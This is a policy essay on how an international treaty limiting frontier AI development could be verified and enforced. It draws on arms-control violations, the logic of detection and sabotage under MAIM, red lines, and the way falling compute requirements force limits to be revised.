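Governments can be tempted to violate a treaty by much less than a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union broke one to save money on a radar, and Russia broke another for a missile of limited military value. Neither seems to have expected a heavy penalty, and a small gain can be enough when the penalty is light. A covert AI project could offer a much larger gain. Iraq's nuclear weapons program is a closer comparison in that respect, and Iraq spent billions of dollars on it while fighting a long war with Iran.

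Detection was also slow. The radar was the easiest violation to see, and the United States still took about four or five years to find it. The missile and the Iraqi programme went on for close to a decade before anyone had strong evidence of them, and the biological programme went on for about 17 years. Detection at these speeds might be just quick enough for the slow covert projects that the AI Futures Project expects under Plan A, but it could easily be too slow under a halt.

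Satellites are much better now than in 1983, and analysts looking for AI projects would know to check for large power supplies. But Tarmiya shows that they may find a building and still misunderstand its purpose. This mistake would be easier to make with a data centre, since lawful and forbidden ones contain the same machines. Chemical weapons inspectors have an easier task, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, because sarin has no civilian use.

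Defectors supplied crucial evidence about both the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which supports Scher and others' high hopes for whistleblowers. But such defectors were very rare. According to FAS, Biopreparat employed 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. If it employed about that many for the 15 years before Pasechnik left, each had roughly a 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 30,000 chance of exposing the programme in a given year. The earlier example of a hidden data centre assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance, which gives a project with 500 informed staff a 39% chance of exposure in its first year and 92% over five years. At 1 in 20,000, those chances fall to 2.5% and 12%.

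A rate based on one defection is very uncertain, and Western agencies may have had informants they never disclosed. The Soviet Union also made it hard for its citizens to leave. AI researchers generally travel more and have foreign colleagues, and a treaty could offer them asylum and money. But a government running a secret AI project would probably take away its researchers' passports.

Iraq also shows how advance notice can help a violator hide evidence. Davis and Kay report that every inspection before 28 June 1991 came with at least six hours' notice, and that Iraq frustrated all of them by hiding things or refusing entry. MIRI's draft gives 24 hours' notice. An owner could not remove 100,000 chips in a day, but it could delete a forbidden model and its training records in much less time. The Iraqis tried to blow up some of their magnets, but the metal was too thick for the explosives,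 and inspectors dug the remains out of the desert. A deleted model leaves nothing comparable, so AI inspectors would depend more on records that the owner had already handed over and could not change.

An AI inspectorate would also be harder to staff than a nuclear or chemical one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would have trouble hiring people who could recognise an unfamiliar training method, and more trouble keeping them.

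Some arms control practices could transfer to AI with little change. In several treaties, the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal what the satellites were meant to monitor. Every clause of this kind in the 33-treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied comes from an agreement between two states. The United States and China could make the same promise about data centres before they agreed on any limits. Hiding a data centre would then be a violation, even if nobody could prove what its chips were doing.

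Baker also finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. After Iraq's violations, governments gave the IAEA wider access to sites that countries had not declared as nuclear. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to start with a modest AI agreement, but it also means that the first version may fail. If that failure gave one state a decisive advantage, there might be no chance to negotiate a stronger agreement.

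### Violations nobody found

We know about these violations only because someone discovered them, so they may make detection look more reliable than it is. Baker reports that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, but a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in that record. He also counts the INF system as a success. The United States detected the missile, but only years after the inspections ended, and it could not make Russia give it up.

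Luck played a large part in two of the discoveries. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, there would have been no Gulf War, and Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb by 1992 or 1993. If Pasechnik had not defected, the West might have gone on underestimating the Soviet biological programme until another insider left, as Ken Alibek did in 1992. Other programmes may have gone undetected because no such event exposed them.

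The historical record also undercounts successful deterrence, because governments that decide against cheating for fear of being caught rarely leave public evidence of that decision. Davis and Kay found a partial example in Iraq, which rejected one method of enriching uranium partly because buying the equipment might have attracted attention. Fear of detection changed how Iraq cheated but didn't stop it from trying.

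A list of violations also leaves out false alarms. In the 1980s the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two lasers at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, that could attack satellites. Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to visit, but the party leadership refused in 1987, after its staff warned that visitors would notice how old the equipment was. When American scientists visited in 1989, they found lasers no more powerful than ones that Western factories could buy. Moscow had let a false accusation stand for years rather than reveal that its technology was behind. A government with disappointing AI might turn inspectors away for the same reason.

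## Responding to a suspected violation

An American satellite photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and the radar was still standing six years later. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms-control agency, had worried about this kind of outcome in "After Detection—What?", an article he published in January 1961 during the debate over a nuclear test ban. He argued that good inspections would not deter a government that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction to its cheating. Roberts (2001) quotes the passage in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* and asks how well it has aged.

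In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Iklé (1960) considered several reactions a violator might face: world opinion, the injured country's political response, military steps to restore the position that country would have had without an agreement, and steps that go further. He expected little from world opinion because its "memory is so short", and he thought sanctions would impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones.

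Threatening to return to open competition is also a weak deterrent, because a cheater risks little if that is the worst that can happen. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". With AI, the cheater might even end up ahead. If two countries agree to halt and one secretly carries on for a year, the other is a year behind when it finds out and restarts.

A government may also be unwilling to respond in kind. Roberts points out that the United States was not going to answer Russian violations of the Biological Weapons Convention by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969. A government that joined MIRI's halt because it believed superintelligence would kill everyone could hardly threaten to build it.

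Iklé wanted governments to show that they would go beyond restoration and arm themselves against the violator for the long term. They would have to make a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and accepting a more dangerous military competition. The violator would then have to weigh a quick gain against years of decline, a threat that works only if the quick gain is not decisive.

### Why governments hesitate

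Evidence of cheating is rarely conclusive. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, complains that the word "detect" makes it sound as if inspectors either find a violation or don't, when evidence comes in degrees. He cites the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union declared a stock of missiles that did not match the CIA's production records. Moscow might have hidden some missiles, or the CIA might have miscounted. Chip registers would produce many similar mismatches.

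The best evidence may also come from a source that a government cannot reveal. Russia kept asking how the United States knew about its banned missile, and an answer could have led the United States to lose the source. In an AI case, the source might be an engineer inside the covert project. Publishing what she said could convince other countries, but it could also get her killed and leave nobody to report on the project's progress.

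A government that keeps its evidence secret has to ask others to trust it, and past mistakes make that trust harder to win. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to persuade many friendly governments, and some scientists concluded that the yellow spots it offered as evidence were bee droppings. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and then could not convince its critics that the factory had worked on weapons. Roberts lists both episodes among the reasons allies came to doubt American evidence. He adds that some governments found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help impose penalties.

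Fear of war restrains governments most when the violator has nuclear weapons. Iklé wrote in 1961, as the two superpowers were approaching mutual assured destruction, which ruled out military punishment. By 2001, Roberts could include pre-emptive strikes as an option because the main violators were weaker states such as Iraq and North Korea. The options in a dispute between the United States and China would again be closer to those of 1961.

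The injured country may also want to save the agreement. Iklé expected such a country to protect long-term policies that seemed more valuable than "countering an accomplished evasion". Under Plan A, a government that left the agreement over some hidden chips would lose its access to the other side's data centres and free millions of declared chips from any limit. It might therefore sensibly tolerate a small violation, and a rival that understood this could cheat a little at a time.

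Other countries may not help much. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments in Iraq's, because they did not feel threatened. A superintelligence project could threaten everyone, which should make a coalition easier to build, but only among governments that believe in the danger.

Roberts found few cases where outside pressure had restored compliance without regime change. He regarded Iraq as a continuing failure, although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996.

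### The time budget

Governments also need time to confirm a suspicion, which adds a term to the condition for stopping a violation:

detection + confirmation + decision + action < breakout time

Under the deadlines in MIRI's draft treaty, confirming a suspected violation could take about a week if the accused cooperated. The other figures in this table are invented, but they illustrate how much a regime gains by having inspectors in place.

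| Step | Inspectors already on site | Intelligence services alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| Confirmation | 1 week | 2 months |
| Decision | 1 week | 3 months |
| Action | 1 week | 1 month |
| Total | 5 weeks | 12 months |

Inspectors on site would allow a response in time to stop a project that needed three months, whereas a response based on intelligence services alone would come nine months late. Neither could stop a project that needed only three weeks. Daley writes that the regime "provides information, not a warning" if inspectors find a forbidden training run after its owner has copied the finished model. He wants chips to report on their work during training, and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious results.

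Analysts disagree about how long an intelligence recursion would take. David Abecassis, in MIRI's essay on refining MAIM, warns that it could move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja describe his view as "days to weeks", though he gives no figure. They reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond.

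The evidence on both sides is thin. Abecassis writes only that others find a very fast recursion plausible, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not say which projections they mean. Arnold, in his essay for AI Frontiers, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a "fast takeoff" as one lasting minutes, hours or days. This is a scenario, not a measurement. Nobody has observed a full recursion, and no newer estimate appears to have settled the question.

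How long the recursion would take depends partly on how much of the research is spent waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose superintelligence is five years of human research away. AI systems that did all of that research ten times faster would need six months, and at a hundred times faster they would need 18 days. But if one of the five years consisted of training runs that cleverer researchers could not shorten, the recursion would take at least a year. People who expect it to take days must therefore think that AI researchers could get by with few long experiments, or could find ways to make them much shorter.

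Even a recursion lasting several months might leave rivals little time to respond. Abecassis points out that AI systems doing acceptable work, such as writing ordinary software, could switch to designing their successors. The owner would not have to build anything visible to satellites, so rivals might need most of those months just to notice the change. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that recursion might be too late to intervene. In that case, they say, inspections could support earlier red lines that leave more time to respond.

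### What a warning sign proves

A single sign of cheating is usually weaker evidence than it seems, though acting on it could save governments time. Suppose 5% of rivals cheat, and a warning sign appears in 80% of cheating cases and 10% of innocent ones. Among 1,000 rivals, 40 of the 50 cheaters would show the sign, and so would 95 of the 950 innocent rivals. Only 40 of those 135 rivals, or about 30%, would be cheating.

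Suppose analysts look for a second sign that is equally reliable and independent of the first. It would appear in 32 of the 40 cheating cases and in nine or ten of the 95 innocent ones, so there is a 77% chance that a rival showing both signs is cheating. If the second sign is absent, the chance falls to about 9%.

Independent signs are hard to find. A company expanding an ordinary data centre would need both a new substation and a large order of cooling equipment, so the two may not be separate evidence of a covert project. Two informants may have heard the same rumour. If the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds nothing and the chance stays at 30%.

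Officials' prior beliefs also matter. An official who thinks that 30% of rivals cheat would be 77% sure of a violation after one warning, while a colleague who starts from 5% would need two warnings to be about as sure. O'Neill stresses that both can be reasoning correctly, since their starting beliefs may rest on real knowledge of the other government. A cabinet could therefore split over a warning even if everyone agreed on how reliable it was.

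O'Neill also found that better inspections can make a warning less convincing because they deter cheating. Suppose a new system gives a warning in 90% of cheating cases and 5% of innocent ones, and only 1% of rivals cheat because they know how well it works. Among 1,000 rivals, it would flag nine cheaters and about 50 innocent governments, so a warning would mean only a 15% chance of cheating. The new system catches a larger share of cheaters, raises fewer false alarms and deters more violations than the old one, but its users should doubt each warning more. O'Neill therefore thought the Reagan administration was wrong to judge inspections by how little doubt they left.

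### Strike or wait

Arnold imagines a government that receives uncertain evidence that its rival is close to superintelligence. The government can wait for clearer evidence and risk letting the rival finish first, or attack a rival that may have done nothing wrong.

The better choice depends on how bad leaders think each outcome would be. Suppose they rate the harm from letting a real covert project succeed at 100, from attacking an innocent rival at 50, and from attacking a guilty one, which might retaliate, at 20. If attacks always work, attacking does less expected harm than doing nothing once the chance of guilt exceeds about 38%. By these ratings, the leaders should hold off after one warning and attack after two.

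If leaders fear permanent domination and put the harm from the rival's success at 300, the threshold drops to 15%. A single warning would then justify an attack, even though seven in ten such attacks would hit an innocent country. These leaders would still do better to wait for the second sign if it would arrive in time, since their average loss would be about 26, compared with 41 if they attacked at once. A shorter breakout time gives them less chance to wait.

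An innocent government would have good reason to fear a rival that attacked after a single alarm. If each review of the rival's evidence had a 10% chance of producing a false alarm, four independent reviews would have a 34% chance of producing at least one. The government might hide or fortify its data centres, and the rival could take that as a further sign of guilt.

A state might also attack first. In the spiral that Arnold describes, each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each wants to strike first, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. Schelling had illustrated this problem with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

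The burglar comparison is imperfect because a country that lost a data centre could still retaliate. The pressure is probably greatest on a government that expects to lose its own project and does not want to be the only one to lose one.

Arnold also expects governments to spread false information that makes them look less advanced, since a country that seems far behind has less to fear from saboteurs. Rivals would then have reason to distrust a government even when it was telling the truth.

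Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states that could not see what their rivals were doing would panic anyway, and that agreed procedures would make panic less likely. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that states would be calm without MAIM. But a public policy of early sabotage also gives an innocent government reason to expect an attack on uncertain evidence, so the policy could reduce panic only if innocent governments could clear themselves quickly.

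### Precise and ambiguous red lines

Clear red lines would leave governments less to guess about. Abecassis says a good red line meets three conditions: a rival must cross it to do the dangerous thing, others can see when the rival crosses it, and everyone knows where it is. He thinks it is hard for a red line at intelligence recursion to meet them, because each new model helps researchers a little more than the last. A rival could reach a tenfold speed-up through ten improvements of 26% each, a tactic strategists call salami slicing, and no single improvement would look like grounds for an attack.

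The words "fully autonomous" also leave room for evasion. A laboratory could have AI systems do all its research while one employee approves each step. Its government could then say, more or less truthfully, that a human was still involved.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not depend on exact red lines. They argue that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people, while tax law, which tries to be exact, is particularly fragile. A rival that does not know where the line is may also stay further away from it. However, they agree that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too empty to influence anyone, and they expect governments to clarify their red lines through continuing talks.

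The legal comparison leaves out the court, which decides what is reasonable when two people disagree and can usually enforce its decision. Nuclear powers have no such court, so the accuser decides for itself and the accused rejects the verdict. Israel, for instance, had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. American officials had assumed that possessing a weapon counted as introducing it, but in 1968 Israel's ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested to them that a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or announced it.

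An exact red line has the opposite weakness, since a rival can go right up to it and work around it. A limit on training computation would permit a run just below the limit, and Abecassis notes that developers can improve a model considerably after training. If a rival crosses an exact line slightly, the government that drew it must also either respond to a minor violation or show that it did not mean what it said.

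The two sides agree more than they seem to. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which rivals can observe more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja would also accept earlier lines once inspections could support them. But their purposes differ, because Abecassis wants to prevent advanced AI altogether, whereas MAIM would let much of its development continue.

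Early red lines might also solve a problem in MAIM that Abecassis calls circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. A large data centre is visible to satellites while it is being built, so a red line at that stage would need less cooperation from rivals. But many countries would cross it for harmless reasons, such as building a commercial cloud service. Bombing the building would be far too severe, so early red lines make sense only if governments have milder responses available.

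### From inspection to sabotage

Governments can respond to a suspected violation in many ways. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence think tank, lists options ranging from inaction to military action, including revising the agreement, imposing sanctions and breaking another arms-control limit in return.

The table compares six responses to a suspected AI violation. The ratings are rough judgements because governments have little experience using these measures against AI projects.

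| Response | Time to take effect | Reversibility | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on demand | Days, if the accused cooperates | High, though inspectors remember what they saw | Low |
| Temporary shutdown of a declared site | Hours or days, if the accused cooperates | High | Low |
| Chip cut-off | Months or years | High | Moderate |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Months or years | Fairly high | Moderate |
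| Cyber sabotage | Days, after long preparation | Partial | High |
| Missile or air strike | Hours, after preparation | None | Very high |

Inspection is the response that does the least harm if the suspicion is wrong. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections (1989)* analyses how short-notice inspections affect both the chance of detection and the value of cheating to the evader. Such inspections could reduce the value of cheating in AI development, because a covert team that had to be ready to hide everything within a day might use fewer chips or stop work often.

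Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security that might lead even an innocent country to refuse an inspection to protect its secrets. Suppose the chance of cheating is 30% after one warning, and that 90% of cheaters and 20% of innocent governments would refuse. A refusal would raise the chance of cheating to 66%. If better safeguards for secrets cut refusals by innocent governments to 5%, a refusal would raise it to 89%. Safeguards that protect the inspected country would also give its rivals clearer evidence of whether it is cheating.

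Cutting off a country's chip supply takes effect slowly because the chips it already has keep working, and a large covert project could finish a training run without buying more chips. A cut-off would do more against a project that still had to grow for several years. Smuggling would weaken the cut-off, and the accused country might retaliate by restricting its own exports.

Sanctions are slow too, but they sometimes help. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, believed sanctions had played an important part in bringing its leaders to a deal, according to Roberts. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea built nuclear weapons. A government that expected AI to make it dominant within a year would have even less reason to give in to sanctions that took two years to hurt.

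Sabotage can be quick if hackers already have access to the target, but Abecassis doubts it would do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Abecassis reports that in exercises where players represented the American and Chinese governments, sabotage often slowed both sides' AI projects, but he had not yet seen it stop one. He acknowledges that the sample is small. A delay could still be useful if it gave inspectors time to confirm their suspicions.

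MAIM's escalation ladder assumes that a government can start with mild measures and move to harsher ones if those fail. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but it takes time. If leaders allowed two months for a chip cut-off to work and another six for sanctions, eight months would pass before they ordered any sabotage. That might be acceptable under Plan A, where the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need more than a decade. But a six-month recursion would be over by then, so leaders who feared one would have to go almost straight from a refused inspection to sabotage.

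Governments could save time by making some decisions in advance. Daley wants them to agree on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond, beginning with measures such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. Nervous leaders would also find an automatic response harder to avoid. But an automatic attack triggered by one warning would usually hit an innocent country, so governments should make only reversible measures automatic.

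A temporary shutdown is the most promising of these options. The two countries could agree to switch off the chips at any declared site under suspicion until inspectors had finished. If computing time were worth $2 per chip per hour, shutting down 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million, a modest price for avoiding a military attack. The accuser could pay this cost if the suspicion proved false, which would discourage frivolous complaints.

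A government cannot switch off a hidden site without admitting it exists, so its rivals would have to start with questions. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* recommends that agreements include procedures for consultation and clarification as well as penalties. Washington and Beijing could ask such questions through the incident channel they announced in September, but if one gave an unconvincing answer, the other would have no agreed next step.

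## Why the rules would need constant revision

Negotiators have to write limits around the technology of the day, and AI changes much faster than missiles or reactors did. A government could therefore detect a violation quickly and respond well, but still be enforcing a rule that no longer prevents anything dangerous. MIRI has already amended its draft treaty, which no government has signed, by adding a limit on memory after simulations exposed a loophole.

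### Fewer chips for the same capability

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. MIRI's draft assumes that the amount needed falls threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate at about sixfold.

Ho and colleagues combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models in the same generation share a training recipe but use different amounts of computation, so the comparison shows how much extra computation improves capability. The researchers attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods.

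The estimated gain is four- or fivefold a year using the two older Llama generations, but twentyfold using Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but have no strong reason to exclude it, so their range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. For models with the best methods of their time, their central estimate is ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an older estimate of two- to sixfold.

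The table shows how many chips a project would need in later years if it needs 100,000 today.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After four years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 | 8 years |
| Sixfold | 17,000 | 2,800 | 77 | 5 years |
| Ninefold | 11,000 | 1,200 | 15 | 4 years |

Satellites can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. If the number of chips needed for a given project falls by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 100,000 today would need fewer than 10,000 in just over two years. If it falls by a factor of six, that would take about 15 months. After two years, 10,000 chips that a state had already hidden could do what takes 90,000 today at the threefold rate, or 360,000 at the sixfold rate.

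The computation needed to reach a given capability may fall more slowly for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in computation may explain most of the measured efficiency gains, more than the passage of time does, because some methods save more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a cap on training would slow the decline, and a covert team with a few hundred chips would not get the full benefit of methods that companies developed on a hundred thousand. But the evidence comes from the first stage of training, not the later stages that produce reasoning models.

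An effective limit on research would help a lot. If a ban slowed a sixfold yearly gain to a tenth of its pace, the weaker end of Scher's guess, the project in the table would still need about 49,000 chips after four years, compared with 77 without a ban. If the ban only halved the pace, the project would need 2,800, so governments would gain a few years at most.

A ban also cannot take back methods that researchers already know. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) sorts the changes that could undermine a halt by how easily governments could reverse them. He rates better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. A state's refusal to accept inspections is reversible, since a later government could accept them.

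Some changes would make a limit on training obsolete almost at once. Developers can now make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which uses computation that a training limit doesn't count. Doing this on a large scale still requires large clusters, so inspectors of declared sites might notice it.

A dangerous model that had already been trained would be a worse problem. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model existed, governments would have to monitor what people did with small clusters, but MIRI's draft does not restrict clusters of up to 16 chips. Deleting the model would not solve this, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves more along the way. Even if an agreement required secure hardware, the hardware's owner would be better placed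 than any outside thief to extract the model.

### Better hiding and better finding

AI could help a state hide a forbidden project, but also help its rivals find it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models this contest for secret nuclear weapons programmes.

The model starts concealment at a score of 20 and detection at 50, on the assumption that inspectors are well ahead today. Concealment then improves along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, as companies develop AI systems, 3D printers and design software that a weapons programme could use. Detection improves in steps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, because governments have usually upgraded inspections only after a crisis.

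The chance of finding a secret programme depends on the gap between the two scores. It is about 50% when the scores are equal, close to 100% when the detection score is much higher, and never below 10%. States attempt a secret programme about once every 20 years. The table shows the chance that at least one programme goes undetected within ten years. In the last column, governments make three much larger improvements to detection, in the first, third and sixth years.

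| Time for concealment to double at first | Ordinary improvements in detection | Large, early improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

Allison and Herzog also ran a version in which a large lead for concealment over detection tempts up to four times as many states to try to build the bomb. The two figures in the last row then rise to 76% and 59%. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the danger if concealment improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very rapidly, they conclude, containing the danger would require controlling the enabling technology itself or giving states fewer reasons to want the bomb.

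Much of this follows from the scores Allison and Herzog chose. Detection never rises above 82 in any scenario, while concealment can reach 120, so concealment will eventually overtake detection if it improves fast enough. The 0.3% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model's formula has concealment overtaking detection about four months after the ten years end. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise thinking about the problem, not as a forecast. Its most useful lesson may be that, when concealment is improving quickly, making an improvement in detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling its size.

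The part about institutions applies well to AI. Companies have commercial reasons to develop more efficient training methods, including ways to spread training over many sites, while inspectors need budgets, tests and the consent of the governments they inspect. The physical part applies less well, because the model limits concealment partly on the grounds that a bomb needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium however good the designer's software is. The number of chips an AI project needs is falling, so concealment could improve more than it does in the model.

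On the other hand, detection of AI projects could also improve gradually. As soon as each new commercial AI model came out, an intelligence agency could use it to search satellite images and customs records. The nuclear model also leaves out false alarms, which would matter more for AI because lawful and forbidden data centres look alike.

### What can be attacked, protected or kept secret

MAIM assumes that states can break into each other's data centres, and most inspection schemes assume that owners can't break into the inspectors' equipment. As AI systems become better hackers, either assumption could fail.

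In an earlier example, a Chinese leader had a 50% chance of stopping an American project by sabotage, so attempting it would lower the risk of domination by 15 percentage points. If AI helped the Americans find and fix their security flaws, and the chance of success fell to 20%, sabotage would lower the risk by only 6 points. A much smaller danger of war would then be enough to deter it. If AI helped the attackers more, and the chance rose to 80%, sabotage would lower the risk by 24 points.

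The two governments might disagree about which of these had happened, because the surest way to find out whether an attack works is to carry it out. A planned security upgrade could also provoke sabotage, because hackers who expected it to end their access to a rival's network would have a reason to use that access beforehand.

Countries would probably not benefit equally. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues observe in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026) that the different abilities of frontier models have tended to improve together. If that continues, the country closest to superintelligence will probably also have the best AI for attacking and defending computers. The project that MAIM most needs to stop would then be the hardest to sabotage without missiles.

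Inspection equipment would also need regular review. Barnett points out that monitoring can fail even if nobody has defeated it, because governments may stop trusting it once they think someone could. The fallback would be to switch the chips off, so an agreement that was easy to keep while both sides trusted the sensors could become very burdensome after one demonstration of a successful hack.

AI may also affect how long secrets last. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as what a cabinet decided, from secrets about the physical world, such as how a weapon works. An AI system might work out either kind without spying. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much of today's online security, and kept it secret for years before outside researchers independently discovered and published it. A capable AI system might similarly rediscover a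 rival's secret training method. This would shorten the rival's lead, but it would also make the method available to more potential cheaters.

Existing secrets could become easier to uncover even as new ones become harder to notice. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a small data centre could make important discoveries that are "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside".

The value of winning could also change. Nuclear-armed states can resist a rival with better AI partly because their missile submarines are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, long before the newest American submarines are due to retire. They present this as an illustration, and whether AI will speed up science that much is still disputed. But if submarines became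 easy to find, a successful covert AI project would be worth more, and the detection rate that deterred cheating when governments signed the agreement might no longer be high enough.

### More states and new governments

An agreement between the United States and China makes sense while few others can afford a dangerous project. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. If the number of chips needed fell threefold a year, the cost would drop to about $39 million after four years. If it fell sixfold a year, the cost would drop to about $2.4 million, which many universities could afford, though buildings, power and staff would add to the total.

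The danger also grows with the number of potential cheaters, even if each one is unlikely to cheat. If two states each had a 2% chance of starting a covert project in a given year, there would be a 4% chance that at least one did. With 20 such states, the chance would be 33%. Some of the newcomers might not be states, and a threat to bomb data centres would do little to deter a group that rented its chips.

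Barnett worries that more countries will have serious AI industries and that fewer will follow either Washington or Beijing. The two governments could not then count on their allies to join an agreement. He recommends that governments limit how many AI chips small buyers can purchase and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would keep the chips where inspectors could find them. It would also leave many countries dependent on a few foreign providers, which could make them more eager to build their own.

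Governments also change. An agreement lasting from 2027 to the start of 2040 would have to survive American presidential elections in 2028, 2032 and 2036, and any of the winners might doubt the danger or dislike the terms. Barnett also expects it to become harder to win support for restraint as businesses, armed forces and ordinary people come to depend on AI and as AI companies gain money and influence. So later leaders could face more pressure to relax the limits even as better algorithms made stricter ones necessary.

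### Three ways to revise a limit

Allison and Herzog recommend that agreements include clauses that adapt to new technology, or permanent technical bodies with the power to update inspections. Governments could also give an agreement an expiry date to force themselves to renegotiate it. These methods differ most in what happens when the parties can't agree.

| Method | If the parties disagree | Main weakness |
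|---|---|---|
| Automatic adjustment | The limit keeps changing on schedule | The schedule may be badly wrong |
| Standing technical body | In MIRI's draft, the old limit returns after 30 days | Each superpower has a veto |
| Expiry date | The agreement ends | Everyone can prepare for the end |

An automatic rule could divide the training limit each year by the expected gain in efficiency. Starting from the 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft, the limit after four years would be about 1.2 × 10^22 if efficiency were expected to triple each year, or 8 × 10^20 if it were expected to grow sixfold. If the schedule assumed a threefold gain and the true figure was sixfold, a lawful training run after four years could use 16 times as much effective compute as the negotiators intended. If they made the opposite mistake, the limit would be 16 times stricter than necessary.

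Governments could try to adjust the limit based on measured progress. In simulations, the method that Ho and colleagues developed usually detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation, which seems right, because it is far too unreliable to justify changing a treaty by itself. It also relies on public test scores for new frontier models. A halt would stop new frontier models from appearing, and under a looser agreement, a government that wanted to avoid tighter limits could withhold its best scores.

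A technical body could weigh evidence that a fixed formula would leave out. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would test medium-sized models that developers had trained with permission. The tests would show how much capability a given amount of computation now produces. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training, cluster size and research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval.

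An emergency limit that lapses after a month can be set quickly, but a superpower that profited from the outdated limit could just wait out the emergency one. The draft could instead keep an emergency limit in force until both superpowers agreed to relax it. Neither could then block a necessary change, but either could hold the other to a limit that turned out to be needlessly strict. The superpowers would therefore fight hard over who heads the technical body that sets these limits.

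Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority of members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without a new round of ratification. However, a majority vote can't settle a dispute between two parties, and the superpowers would be unlikely to let smaller countries outvote them on AI.

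Expiry dates force governments to review the rules, but they put the whole agreement at risk. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years. The two governments extended it in 2021, two days before it was due to expire. Its terms allowed only one extension, and it expired in February 2026. A known end date also weakens the threat of losing future cooperation. A government that expected an AI agreement to end could lawfully prepare data centres and staff to use once it ended.

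### What governments reveal and demand when they renegotiate

Every revision affects the parties differently. For example, a limit on memory would restrict China, with its H20 chips, more than a limit on arithmetic speed would. Each government would therefore suspect, sometimes correctly, that the other was choosing technical definitions for strategic reasons.

Under a ban on research, even asking for a tighter limit could arouse suspicion. If Chinese officials said that a new method had made the training limit too generous, the Americans would want to know whether the officials had learned about it from a spy, by accident or through a secret Chinese project. An honest government might keep quiet to avoid such questions, and the limit would stay too high.

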